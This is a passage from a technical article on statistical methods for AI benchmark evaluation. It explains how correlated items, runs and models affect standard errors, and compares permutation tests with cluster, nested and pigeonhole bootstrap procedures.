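With success rates that follow the beta distribution described earlier, the constructed benchmark would have about 22 items that the model gets right on all 16 runs and about 8 that it gets wrong on all 16. These items count towards the mean score like any other, but their correlations with other items are undefined because their scores don't vary across runs.

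Centring can hide this problem and create a worse one by making these items appear perfectly correlated. Subtracting the row mean of such an item leaves a row of zeros. Subtracting the column means then leaves the difference between each run's average score and the average across runs, with the sign reversed. These values are the same for all 30 items, whether the model always gets them right or always gets them wrong, and they remain the same after scaling. Even if the other 70 items were uncorrelated, the formula would give an effective size of about 10 for the 100 items.

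These items should therefore be removed before centring. The total correlation then describes only the items that vary, and the number of such items depends on which models or how many runs the matrix contains.

### Scores of 0 and 1

Benchmark scores are often 0 or 1, so they cannot follow a matrix normal distribution. Theorem 1 still applies, because it is algebra and holds for any centred matrix of numbers. The effective number in Theorem 2 still gives the right variance for the estimated covariance of two models if their scores are independent of each other and the items are correlated in the same way for both. The argument about products needs those two conditions, but it does not need normal data.

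That last condition often fails. Suppose a weak model solves an easy item 50% of the time and a hard item 10% of the time, while a strong model solves them 90% and 50% of the time. The weak model's variance is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) on the easy item and 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) on the hard one, while the strong model's is 0.09 on the easy item and 0.25 on the hard one. The product rule requires the ratio between the two items' variances to be the same for every model. The ratio is the same across repeated runs of one model, because each item has the same success rate in every run.

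*Hypothesis Testing for the Covariance Matrix in High-Dimensional Transposable Data* (2014) shows that data can have a product covariance without being normal. Its model builds each entry of the matrix as a weighted sum of independent variables, with fixed weights and any distribution, and includes the matrix normal as a special case. The model is useful for continuous scores such as ratings or averages over many runs, but it does not fit single right-or-wrong answers because these weighted sums will rarely equal exactly 0 or 1.

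Binary scores also limit how large a correlation can be. If models pass one item half the time and another 95% of the time, their correlation cannot exceed 0.23, even if every model that passes the harder item also passes the easier one. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty can therefore have a low total correlation even when some of its items are largely redundant.

### Additive effects and the product rule

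The simplest description of a benchmark treats each score as the sum of an item effect, because some items are easier, a model effect, because some models are better, and independent noise. If both effects are random, this additive description contradicts the matrix normal model. Suppose two models' scores on one item have a correlation of 0.5, because they share the item effect, and one model's scores on two items have a correlation of 0.2, because they share the model effect. The matrix normal model's product rule predicts a correlation of 0.1 between one model's score on the first item and the other model's score on the second. In the additive description, those two scores share neither effect, so their correlation is zero.

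*Transposable regularized covariance models with an application to missing data imputation* (2009) points out that a model can have the same mean and variance for every entry as the matrix normal but different covariances between entries, unless the rows are uncorrelated and the columns are too.

Centring solves the problem when the row and column effects are purely additive, because subtracting the row and column means removes them. It does not remove a model's particular strength on one template. If two related models share such a strength but their runs are independent, their scores on the same item are correlated only through that strength, and the product rule fails again. The rule is therefore much more reliable for describing what the data would look like if the columns were independent than for estimating how strongly the rows and the columns are each correlated.

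### Test statistics that vary too much

The main purpose of the Cardio study was to find genes connected with the disease. For each gene, Efron compared the 19 patients with the 44 healthy people and expressed the difference as a z-value. If the arrays are independent, the z-values of genes unrelated to the disease have a standard deviation of 1. But the middle of the distribution, where most genes should be unrelated, had a standard deviation of 1.57, so the z-values were overdispersed. At the usual 5% cut-off, about 21% of the unrelated genes would appear significant.

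One explanation is that the arrays are positively correlated, so 63 arrays hold less information than the test assumes. Another is that the patients and the healthy people differ in ways that weren't measured. Efron compared the first 22 healthy people with the other 22 and found an even larger spread, 1.87, which makes the second explanation less plausible.

Allen and Tibshirani (2012), in *Inference with Transposable Data*, derive how much the spread of the z-values grows. The variance of the difference between two group averages depends on the average correlation inside each group, so this is again the design effect for a mean. For example, a study might compare 25 older models with 25 newer ones on every item of a benchmark, with a correlation of 0.1 between models of the same generation and none across generations. The variance of each item's z-value would then be 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4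 instead of 1, and about 29% of the items on which the generations do not differ would pass the 5% cut-off. If the correlation were 0.1 between all 50 models, it would cancel in the comparison and would not inflate the variance.

Estimating the noise from the same correlated columns makes the problem worse, because the estimate tends to be too small. Allen and Tibshirani simulated two groups of 25 columns in which neighbouring columns had a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation decreased with distance. The variance of the statistic was 2.8 when the true noise level was known and 3.2 when it was estimated. Shuffling the group labels does not solve the problem, because the possible arrangements of labels are not equally likely when the columns are correlated.

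Correlated rows had much less effect than correlated columns did in their simulations of the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. With 250 correlated rows and independent columns, a standard method estimated that 14.7% of the top 50 findings were false, and the true share was 12.4%. When the columns were also correlated, the estimate was 24.5% and the true share was 5.6%. This overestimate is surprising because overdispersed statistics would normally make the estimate too low. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the method becomes unreliable than that it tends to overestimate.

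Correlation can have a small effect on average and still occasionally cause large errors. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports on about 610,000 datasets with no true effects, some with correlated features and some without. The standard procedure correctly returned no findings in more than 95% of cases. But when the features were correlated, it returned false findings for as many as 20% of all features in some of the remaining datasets. An item-by-item comparison of models could go wrong in the same way, with dozens of items from a few templates falsely reaching significance together.

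### Muralidharan's extension and a correction for both sides

The variance of the number of such findings again depends on the squared correlations. Efron showed in another paper that when the columns are independent, the variance of the share of test statistics below any given value depends on the rows only through their mean squared correlation. Muralidharan (2010), in *Detecting column dependence when rows are correlated*, proves that this still holds when the columns are dependent. For a benchmark, this means that the variance of the number of significant items depends on the item correlations only through their mean square, even when the models are correlated.

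Muralidharan argues that this summary cannot in general be estimated when the columns are dependent, and offers an estimate that errs on the high side. Using that estimate in Efron's formula tends to make the effective number of items too low, which is safer than making it too high. Muralidharan also constructs a test for column dependence using Fisher's transformation, which makes sample correlations approximately normal. Hoff describes this test as conservative and notes that its power still depends on the correlations of both the rows and the columns.

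Allen and Tibshirani try to remove both sets of correlations before testing. Their procedure, which they call sphering, has three steps:

1. Estimate the row means, the column means and the difference between the groups for each row, and subtract them all to leave only noise.
2. Estimate the row and column covariances of the noise together, with a penalty that sets weak relationships to zero. Estimating them separately would let correlation on one side pass for correlation on the other.
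3. Use the two estimates to transform the noise so that its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, then add the group differences back.

In Allen and Tibshirani's simulations, sphering often improved both the ranking of the rows and the estimated false discovery rate. The theory requires matrix normal noise and a column estimate good enough to leave the columns uncorrelated. Because the penalty makes the procedure underestimate the correlations, they also rescale the test statistics so that the middle of the distribution has the spread that theory predicts. The rescaling works only if most rows show no real difference. This is plausible for genes but much less so for benchmark items, since a better model tends to be somewhat better on most of them.

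Sphering also does not change the difference between the group averages, only the estimate of the noise around it. It may help find the items on which two groups of models differ most, particularly when each score is an average over many runs and so closer to normally distributed, but it cannot make up for a benchmark with ten templates.

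## Checking for dependence that no label records

A clustered standard error accounts only for the dependence that its cluster labels capture. A benchmark may record the template of each item but not who wrote it, and few evaluators record which machine handled which run. Analysts can still check for unlabeled dependence, and the best method depends on whether they have a candidate label for the items, a record of the order of the runs, or neither.

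### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the builders of a benchmark kept a list of which contractor wrote each item, and an analyst suspects that items by the same contractor are correlated. The intraclass correlation (ICC) will rarely be exactly zero even if contractors make no difference, so the analyst needs to know how large it can get by chance:

1. Group the items by contractor and compute the ICC of their scores.
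2. Shuffle the contractor labels among the items and compute the ICC again. Each contractor keeps the same number of items, and each item keeps all its runs.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an ICC at least as high as the real one.

In the six-item matrix, the ICC for passages is 0.79. There are ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, and the real split by passage has the highest ICC. The p-value is therefore 0.1, the lowest possible with ten splits.

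The test can miss important correlations in larger benchmarks too. With ten groups of ten items, an ICC has to exceed about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level, but an ICC of 0.09 gives a design effect of 1.8. Analysts should therefore cluster by a known source, such as a passage, even when the test result is not significant. The test is more useful for labels that may or may not matter.

A significant result shows only that the label predicts scores. Difficulty ratings would easily produce one, although they are a composition variable. The labels also have to be assigned without using the scores, because grouping items with similar scores guarantees a high ICC.

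When the groups being compared consist of smaller clusters, a permutation test has to reassign whole clusters. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated how difficult each MMLU question was for 1,000 models, then tried to predict the difficulty from features of the text. The features explained 7.3% of the variation in the 19 science and mathematics subjects and 3.6% in the other 38. But random groups of 19 whole subjects produced gaps this large about 8% of the time, so Paquin and Jain do not rely on the gap. They also tested whether the effects of nine features differed between the two groups of subjects. Five of the differences were significant when they treated questions as independent, but only one was when they used a bootstrap clustered by subject.

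Shuffling labels can also show how much of the correlation they account for. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 language models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They fitted statistical models of the correlations between items, then refitted them after shuffling which benchmark each item belonged to. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the fit of a statistical model with a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark fell from 0.34 to 0.11. When the statistical model also included a general ability shared by all items, the fit fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. The benchmark labels therefore account for some of the correlation between items, but most of it is shared across benchmarks.

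### Runs in a known order

Neighbouring runs often share a machine, a software version or a busy hour, so dependence between runs may follow the order in which they took place. Efron designed a permutation test for this situation:

1. Arrange the scores with a row for each item and a column for each run (genes and arrays in Efron's case). Subtract the row and column means, and preferably scale every row and column to a variance of 1.
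2. Compute the correlation between every pair of columns and take the first eigenvector of the resulting table. This is a list with one number per column that describes the strongest pattern in the data. Columns with large numbers of the same sign tend to be unusually high on the same items and unusually low on the same items.
3. Measure how closely the numbers follow the order of collection. To look for a steady drift, fit a line through them and take its slope. To look for a disturbance that affected a few neighbouring columns, take every block of 2 to 10 consecutive columns, add up the numbers in the block and square the total. The sum of these squares is the test statistic.
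4. Shuffle the numbers thousands of times and count how often the shuffled statistic exceeds the real one.

If the columns are independent draws from one distribution, every order of the numbers is equally likely. This is true no matter how strongly the rows are correlated, so items that share a template cannot cause a false alarm.

Efron applied the block version to the 44 healthy people in the Cardio study. Only 3 of 5,000 random orders gave a higher value than the real order, for a p-value of 0.0006, and arrays 27 to 32 stood out as a block. He also examined a prostate cancer study of 102 men, which he had used elsewhere as a favourable example of microarray technology. The numbers rose almost steadily from the first array to the last, in both patients and healthy men. The readings had drifted during the study, upwards for some genes and downwards for others.

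In an evaluation, the columns are runs of one model in order of their start times. As before, the analyst should first remove any items that every run passes or every run fails. If the evaluator knows the machine or software version instead of the exact times, the test can compare groups of runs. Suppose a provider updated its software after the fifth of eight runs, and the first eigenvector looks like this:

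| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Eigenvector | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.27 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The numbers for the new version add up to 1.36. There are 56 ways to choose three runs out of eight, and no other choice gives a total as far from zero in either direction. Both directions count because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The p-value is 1/56, or 0.018. To compare several machines, the analyst can square each machine's total, divide by its number of runs and add up the results.

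A few runs may not be enough to test for drift. Four runs have only 24 possible orders, and reversing the order with the steepest slope gives an equally steep slope in the opposite direction, so the p-value cannot be below 2/24, or 0.083.

The eigenvector also misses any change that affects all items equally, because centring removes it. Analysts should therefore repeat the test with each run's mean score in place of the eigenvector. Alternating runs between machines also helps, because otherwise a difference between machines may look like drift over time.

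Efron notes that the test can reject even when the columns are independent, if their distributions differ. This made little difference for the Cardio data, where the results barely changed after he gave all arrays the same distribution of values. He is more worried that the test will miss dependence unrelated to the recorded order of the columns, for example if someone has shuffled them.

### Tests that ignore order

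When the order is lost and the rows may be correlated, a large average squared correlation between columns does not show that the columns are dependent, because by Theorem 1 correlated rows alone can produce any average. The variance of the eigenvalues has the same problem, since it depends on the same quantity.

Efron's search for outlying correlations avoids this problem by looking at the extremes. It found seven suspicious pairs of arrays, all within the block that the permutation test had picked out. Another test uses the eigenvalue ratio, the share of the total variation that belongs to the strongest pattern. For the 44 healthy people the ratio was 0.207, higher than in any of 100 simulated datasets with correlated rows and independent columns. When the columns are independent draws from one distribution, the p-values from the eigenvalue ratio test and the permutation test are independent,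 so an analyst can use both.

A drawback of the eigenvalue ratio is that the analyst has to decide how the rows are correlated in the simulation. The range of ratios expected by chance depends considerably on this choice. Efron divided the genes into five equal groups with correlations of about 0.61 inside each group, which matched the total correlation of the real data, but a different arrangement with the same total could give a different answer.

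Muralidharan's test, which uses transformed correlations, also does not depend on order and is available in the R package "colcor". Like Efron's order-free tests, it was built for normally distributed data, and single right-or-wrong answers are not normally distributed.

Hoff proves that some of these difficulties are unavoidable for tests whose false-alarm rate stays the same however the variables are correlated. If such a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects some patterns of dependence more than 5% of the time, it must detect others less than 5% of the time, so the analyst has to decide which pattern to look for. These tests are also useless unless there are more units than variables. To test the 63 people in the Cardio study, Hoff had to use fewer than 63 of the 20,426 genes, and chose 32 because power tends to be highest with about half as many variables as units. A test designed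 to find a pair of positively correlated people gave a statistic of 0.927, higher than the maximum of 0.856 in 5,000 simulations. Similarly, a test of 50 models could use only a few dozen items or averages.

A significant result may also disappear once the analyst finds the right label. Hoff tested 26 Riesling wines on measurements of 15 chemical compounds and got a p-value of 0.007. Allowing for differences between the three countries the wines came from raised the p-value to 0.23. Models from the same developer could produce the same pattern on a leaderboard.

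Repeated runs of one model allow a much simpler test. If answers are independent and each item's success rate stays constant, an item's correct answers are equally likely to fall in any of the runs. The analyst can shuffle the answers to each item separately among the runs and compare almost any statistic with its values on the shuffled data. Even the average squared correlation works here, because the random variation in different items is uncorrelated under the null hypothesis. A small p-value could mean that some runs are copies of each other, or that a fault affected many items within one run. The shuffle is not valid when the columns are different models, because better models are expected to pass more items.

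### Dependence between leaderboard models

Counting distinct models gives the clearest evidence of dependence between them. Of the 1,000 models Paquin and Jain took from the Open LLM Leaderboard, only 869 were distinct checkpoints, and these covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. Hardy and colleagues likewise note that many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A standard error that treats the entries as independent will be too small if the claim is about models in general.

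Paquin and Jain regard the duplicates as harmless for estimating how difficult the questions are. When they split the models at random into two groups of 500, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts members of the same family in both groups, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap. Splitting by family would better test whether the estimates hold for new kinds of models.

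Models may also be correlated without being copies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% expected from random wrong choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

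These averages cannot separate dependence between models from properties of the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally, two models that err independently will agree on 59% of the questions they both get wrong, which is almost as high as the Helm figure.

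Differences in agreement between pairs of models are better evidence that models are correlated. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, after allowing for accuracy and other characteristics. Tempting options alone would not explain why related models agree more. More accurate models also agreed more often, but this is harder to interpret because they get a different set of questions wrong.

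When one model grades another, errors they share can inflate the score. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

### Dependence between leaderboard items

Some correlation between items is expected on any leaderboard, because good models tend to pass more items. Psychologists use the term local dependence for correlation that remains after allowing for the abilities a test is meant to measure. Hardy and colleagues found local dependence under every description of ability they tried, including one with a general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark.

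This is evidence that items are correlated, but the cause could lie in the items or in the models. Two items may overlap in content, or they may both require an answer format that some models ignore, which correlates them across the leaderboard even if their content is unrelated. Hardy and colleagues show mathematically that their method reacts to both causes without distinguishing them.

MMLU's subjects are a simpler case because the label is known and the correlation is clearly between items. Paquin and Jain put its effective sample size "closer to 57 than to 14,042" because it has 57 subjects. It would be exactly 57 only if all questions in a subject were equally difficult, but subject explains about 13.5% of the variation in difficulty. With an average of 246 questions per subject, the design effect formula gives an effective sample size of about 400 for estimating average difficulty,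 or somewhat less because the subjects differ in size. This figure applies to claims about new subjects, not to claims about a version of MMLU with the same 57.

### Counting independent signals

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise the correlations on a leaderboard in a single number, the effective dimensionality. They subtract each task's average score from the matrix and split the remaining variation into separate patterns, where eₖ is the amount of variation in pattern k:

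effective dimensionality = (Σeₖ)² / Σeₖ²

Effective dimensionality is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variation in scores, and 10 if ten patterns contribute equally. Across 4,576 models, the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. The models' rankings on two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96.

Effective dimensionality does not show whether the dependence is between items or between models, because swapping a matrix's rows and columns does not change the size of its patterns. If every row and column has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it equals one divided by the average squared correlation, including each row's or column's correlation of 1 with itself. The Cardio data for healthy people would have an effective dimensionality of about 12.5. As a test, effective dimensionality therefore has the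 same weakness as the average squared correlation.

The number also depends on which models are in the matrix. It ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subsets of the leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, adding one randomly chosen early agent to a group of recent ones raised it in 86% of trials. The choice of models can even reverse the direction of a correlation. MATH and MuSR scores correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selection of 188.

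High effective dimensionality needs checking against chance. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29 with 153 models. Sha and Zhao found that only eight of its patterns were stronger than expected by chance, based on shuffled data, and only one or two appeared reliable when they split the models in half.

Sha and Zhao also compared a pattern with time, much as Efron did. The strongest pattern on SWE-bench Verified was overall ability, and the second strongest separated agents from before and after 2025. It would put a random pair of agents, one from each period, in the right order 97% of the time. The agents are therefore not independent draws from a single unchanging population. They may be correlated because they share base models and tools, or each generation may be good at different tasks, but we can't tell which from the date alone.

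Effective dimensionality is not an effective sample size for a mean score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and an effective dimensionality of 7.9, but this does not make a model's score as uncertain as if it had attempted only eight tasks. A test whose tasks all measure the same ability can have a very low effective dimensionality and still measure that ability precisely, if the tasks are independent draws for the model being tested.

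## Bootstrap intervals and the units to resample

The bootstrap can replace most of the variance formulas above, since it needs only the scores and a rule for redrawing them. That rule determines which claim the interval supports, because the interval excludes uncertainty from anything the analyst keeps fixed across redraws and assumes that separately redrawn units are independent.

### Five bootstraps of one matrix

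The constructed benchmark has 10 templates of 10 items each, with 16 runs of each item. The table gives the average standard error that each of five bootstraps would produce for benchmarks of this kind.

| What the analyst redraws | Bootstrap SE | Claim it suits | True SE for that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, from all 1,600 | 1.2 points | None | |
| Runs, within each item | 0.8 points | The same 100 items | 0.9 points |
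| Items, within each template | 1.8 points | New items from the same ten templates | 1.9 points |
| Items, from all 100 | 3.4 points | None, because items share templates | |
| Whole templates | 9.2 points | New templates | 9.7 points |

Redrawing single items from all 100 breaks up the templates, as redrawing single questions broke up the passages in the six-item example. Almost every redraw contains items from all ten templates, so the redrawn benchmarks differ from each other far less than benchmarks with ten new templates would.

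Qiu found a gap of the same size in real data. Across draws of ten GSM-Symbolic templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, but the standard error computed as if the variants were independent was about 3.4.

*SOTA or Luck?* found that the size of the leading group on SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on the resampling method. The group has 13 models with tasks redrawn freely, 12 with tasks redrawn within each repository, and only 4 with whole repositories reweighted. Clustering made the leaders look better separated, which is the opposite of its usual effect. This can happen if the differences between two models offset each other within repositories, or by chance, since the benchmark has only 12 repositories.

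### The cluster bootstrap

Redrawing whole templates is an example of the cluster bootstrap, which works like this for any kind of cluster:

1. Choose the independent unit for the claim, and label every item with its cluster.
2. Draw as many clusters as the benchmark has, with replacement. Each cluster brings all its items and all their runs, and a cluster that comes up twice counts twice.
3. Compute the score in the same way as for the original data. If the clusters differ in size, the redrawn benchmark may have more or fewer items than the original, so divide by the number it actually has.
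4. Repeat this many times, and take the standard error and percentile interval from the results as in the ordinary bootstrap.

To compare models, the analyst applies each draw of clusters to all of them, so that the models still face the same items.

The six-item matrix has only two passages, so resampling the passages can produce only three scores, which are 0.78 a quarter of the time, 0.50 half the time and 0.22 a quarter of the time. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.20, about the same as Miller's clustered standard error. Treating each passage's average as one observation gave a standard error of 0.28.

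This is the shortfall that Hesterberg describes, with clusters as the units. The observed clusters scatter less around their own average than around the true mean, so with G clusters the bootstrap variance averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance. McCullagh's *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* derives this factor for clusters of equal size. In the constructed benchmark, the factor of 9/10 reduces the true variance of 0.009375 to 0.0084, which gives the standard error of 9.2 points in the table. With two passages, the factor is 1/2 and the standard error is about 30% too small.

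Multiplying the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)) removes this bias and raises it from 9.2 points back to 9.7. Intervals based on few clusters may still have poor coverage and need further remedies.

### Redrawing runs inside redrawn items

Redrawing at every level (templates, then items within each drawn template, then runs within each drawn item) counts some of the noise twice. For the constructed benchmark, this double counting raises the standard error from 9.2 to 9.4 points, which happens to be closer to the true 9.7.

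The double counting is easiest to see with 100 independent items. An item's average over K runs differs from its success rate by random noise with a variance of 0.12/K. The observed item averages therefore already scatter more than the success rates do, and redrawing items reproduces all of that scatter. Redrawing the runs as well adds new noise with a variance of:

(K − 1)/K × 0.12/K

With two runs per item, the true variance of an item average is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, where 0.12 comes from differences between items and 0.06 from run noise. Redrawing the runs as well as the items adds 0.03, which makes the interval 8% wider. With 16 runs, the interval is only 3% wider. The error is largest when items hardly differ in difficulty, because run noise is then most of the variance. If all 100 items were equally hard, redrawing the 16 runs as well would give a variance estimate almost twice the true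 value.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this on a real design. They ran 16 models on 99 LeetCode programming problems, five times each, and then simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three of the models. Their nominal 95% intervals for a claim about new problems had these properties:

| Bootstrap or formula | Coverage across the three models |
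|---|---|
| Binomial formula for all 495 answers | 60 to 72% |
| Redraw problems, keeping their runs | 93.5 to 94.8% |
| Redraw problems, then runs within them | 94.9 to 95.6% |

The second redraw gave slightly better coverage here, although it made the intervals up to 4.8% too wide. Zhou and colleagues explain that percentile intervals are slightly too narrow with 99 problems, and the double counting happens to offset this. The two errors may not cancel in another design. The choice hardly affected the leaderboard. Of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models, 12 were unresolved with the second redraw and 11 or 12 without it, depending on the random seed.

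Simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* show errors in both directions. The texts were grouped by writer. Resampling writers and then texts within each writer was more accurate than resampling writers alone when each writer had a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each had only a few. This fits the formula, because noise within a cluster matters most when the cluster is small.

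Resampling items within clusters also does not make up for having too few clusters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, resamples sentence templates and then the items within them. One of its datasets has three groups of templates and another has four. With three, the estimated variance between templates is a third too small on average, and resampling items within templates cannot correct this. The paper sensibly also reports intervals clustered by item, and treats neither kind as the only estimate.

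For an average score, the simplest sound procedure is to redraw only the independent unit and then apply the G/(G − 1) correction.

### When every item meets every wording

Prompt wordings and judges are crossed with items rather than nested within them, as are models that all attempt the same questions. If the claim is about new wordings as well as new items, both the wordings and the items are samples, and the analyst has to account for the sampling variation in both.

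Suppose a benchmark has 200 independent items and a model answers each of them once under each of 8 wordings, for 1,600 answers in all. The score on item i with wording j is:

score = overall mean + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The item's deviation aᵢ has variance A = 0.10, and the wording's deviation bⱼ has variance B = 0.004. The remainder eᵢⱼ, which includes run noise and any effect a wording has on one particular item, has variance E = 0.12.

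The mean score averages R = 200 item deviations, C = 8 wording deviations and RC = 1,600 remainders, so:

true variance = A/R + B/C + E/(RC) = 0.0005 + 0.0005 + 0.000075

This gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Wordings account for less than 2% of the variance of a single answer, but they contribute as much to the standard error as items do because there are only eight wordings.

Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, compares this true variance with what two bootstraps produce. The naive bootstrap redraws single answers, so its variance is roughly the total variance divided by the number of answers:

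naive variance ≈ (A + B + E)/(RC) = 0.224/1,600

The standard error is then only 1.2 points, because the naive bootstrap divides both the item variance and the wording variance by 1,600, although there are only 200 items and 8 wordings. The understatement grows with the size of the table. Owen calculates that for the 100 million film ratings Netflix released for a competition, the naive bootstrap could understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000.

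Resampling items and keeping all eight answers to each gives 2.4 points. That figure is right for a claim about these eight wordings, but it excludes uncertainty about other wordings.

### Why no bootstrap is exact for a crossed table

An analyst can estimate the true variance of the mean directly from a complete table:

1. Average each item's scores over the wordings, take the variance of these averages and divide it by the number of items. On average this gives A/R + E/(RC).
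2. Average each wording's scores over the items, take the variance of these averages and divide it by the number of wordings. On average this gives B/C + E/(RC).
3. Add the two results. The sum contains E/(RC) twice, so estimate E from what remains after removing the item and wording averages, and subtract E/(RC) once.

In the example, the expected values are 0.000575 + 0.000575 − 0.000075 = 0.001075, which is the true variance.

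The subtraction is a problem for the bootstrap because it gives a negative number on some datasets, whereas the variance of a set of redrawn means can never be negative. McCullagh proves that this formula is the only unbiased estimate among quadratic functions of the scores that treat all rows alike and all columns alike, so no bootstrap of the usual kind can match it. Even for very large tables, no such bootstrap estimates the variance correctly for every combination of A, B and E.

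The proof covers schemes that choose which cells to redraw without using the scores. McCullagh leaves open whether a scheme that depends on the scores could succeed. For an ordinary average over a complete table, the three-step formula is enough without a bootstrap.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

A bootstrap is still useful for statistics without a simple formula and for tables with gaps, such as a leaderboard on which some models have skipped some items. The pigeonhole bootstrap redraws the two sides of the table separately:

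1. Draw 200 items from the 200, with replacement.
2. Separately, draw 8 wordings from the 8, with replacement.
3. Build a new table from the scores where the drawn items and wordings meet. If an item comes up twice and a wording three times, their shared score appears six times.
4. Compute the mean of the new table, and repeat.

To see what this estimates, let uᵢ be the number of times item i is drawn and vⱼ the number of times wording j is drawn. Both counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so their squares have a mean of about 2. In the redrawn total, the item deviation aᵢ has weight uᵢ for each wording drawn. Since uᵢ has a variance of about 1, the items contribute about A/R to the variance, which is correct. The wordings likewise contribute about B/C.

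The remainder eᵢⱼ has weight uᵢvⱼ. Because the two counts are independent, the variance of their product is the mean of uᵢ² times the mean of vⱼ², minus 1, which is about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The remainder therefore counts three times:

pigeonhole variance ≈ A/R + B/C + 3E/(RC)

Owen (2011), in *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, gives this approximation for complete tables. In the example, it gives a standard error of 3.5 points. An exact calculation, which accounts for the limited number of levels on each side, gives 3.4 points. A level's count in R draws has a variance of (R − 1)/R, so the item and wording terms shrink by the same factor as in the cluster bootstrap, and the multiplier of 3 becomes (2 − 1/R)(2 − 1/C) − 1, or 2.74 here.

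The next table splits each variance into its parts, in squared percentage points.

| Method | Items | Wordings | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.75 | 3.3 points |
| Redraw single answers | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.2 points |
| Redraw items only | 4.98 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.4 points |
| Redraw wordings only | 0 | 4.38 | 0.66 | 2.2 points |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 4.98 | 4.38 | 2.06 | 3.4 points |

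Owen also gives an approximation for sparse tables, in which most combinations of row and column are missing. It adds small terms for items and wordings, and gives a standard error of 3.7 points in this example. Those terms disappear when every cell is full, so 3.7 is too high for a complete benchmark.

The same caution applies to Owen's suggested correction, which subtracts twice the naive variance from the pigeonhole variance. This removes the excess in a sparse table, but in the complete table above it removes too much and leaves 2.9 points, below the true 3.3.

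### When the pigeonhole bootstrap is too cautious

The excess variance is about 2E/(RC), so it matters little when A/R or B/C is much larger than that. Owen applied the method to Netflix ratings, which averaged 0.02 stars higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays. In ten redraws of customers and films, the average difference was about eight times its standard deviation, so the method was good enough to show that the difference was real even though it slightly overstates the uncertainty.

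The excess is more serious in a paired comparison of two similar models, where most of the item and wording deviations cancel and the remainder dominates. Suppose the table of differences has no item or wording variance and a remainder variance of 0.24. The true standard error of the gap is 1.2 points, but the pigeonhole bootstrap gives 2.0. A three-point gap is 2.4 true standard errors, which would be significant, but it is only 1.5 of the bootstrap's standard errors, so a test based on the bootstrap would miss it.

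The pigeonhole bootstrap can instead give too small a standard error when one side has few levels. With two wordings instead of eight, its wording term would be half the true size, and its standard error would be 4.6 points when the true one is 5.3. Many evaluations use two or three judges, so the same problem would affect any claim about judges in general. With a single judge, the bootstrap cannot estimate differences between judges, so its standard error leaves them out.

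### Nested redraws of crossed data

Some analysts resample one side of a crossed table and then resample the other side separately within each drawn unit, as if the data were nested. In the example, drawing 200 items and then eight wordings separately for each item gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 3.3. In a real evaluation, an unusually helpful wording raises the score on every item. In this bootstrap, the same wording may be drawn three times for one item and not at all for the next, so its effect averages out over the 200 separate draws.

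*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tests whether agreement between answers is a sign of correctness, uses a nested redraw of this kind. It draws from 53 units, called runners, and then draws cases within each one, although the runners share cases. The paper describes this as a correction for the dominant source of dependence, not as a full two-way resample. That can be adequate if the shared cases contribute little, but the bootstrap doesn't show whether they do.

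A benchmark can combine both structures. If the items come from templates and every item is tested with every wording, the bootstrap resamples templates and wordings separately. It keeps all the items from each drawn template and all the runs for each combination of item and wording.

### Three or more crossed factors

An evaluation may cross items with both wordings and judges. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, extend the method to any number of factors by using random weights. Each item, wording and judge gets its own weight, drawn from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The analyst weights each score by the product of its three weights and computes the weighted mean. Repeating this with new weights gives the bootstrap distribution.

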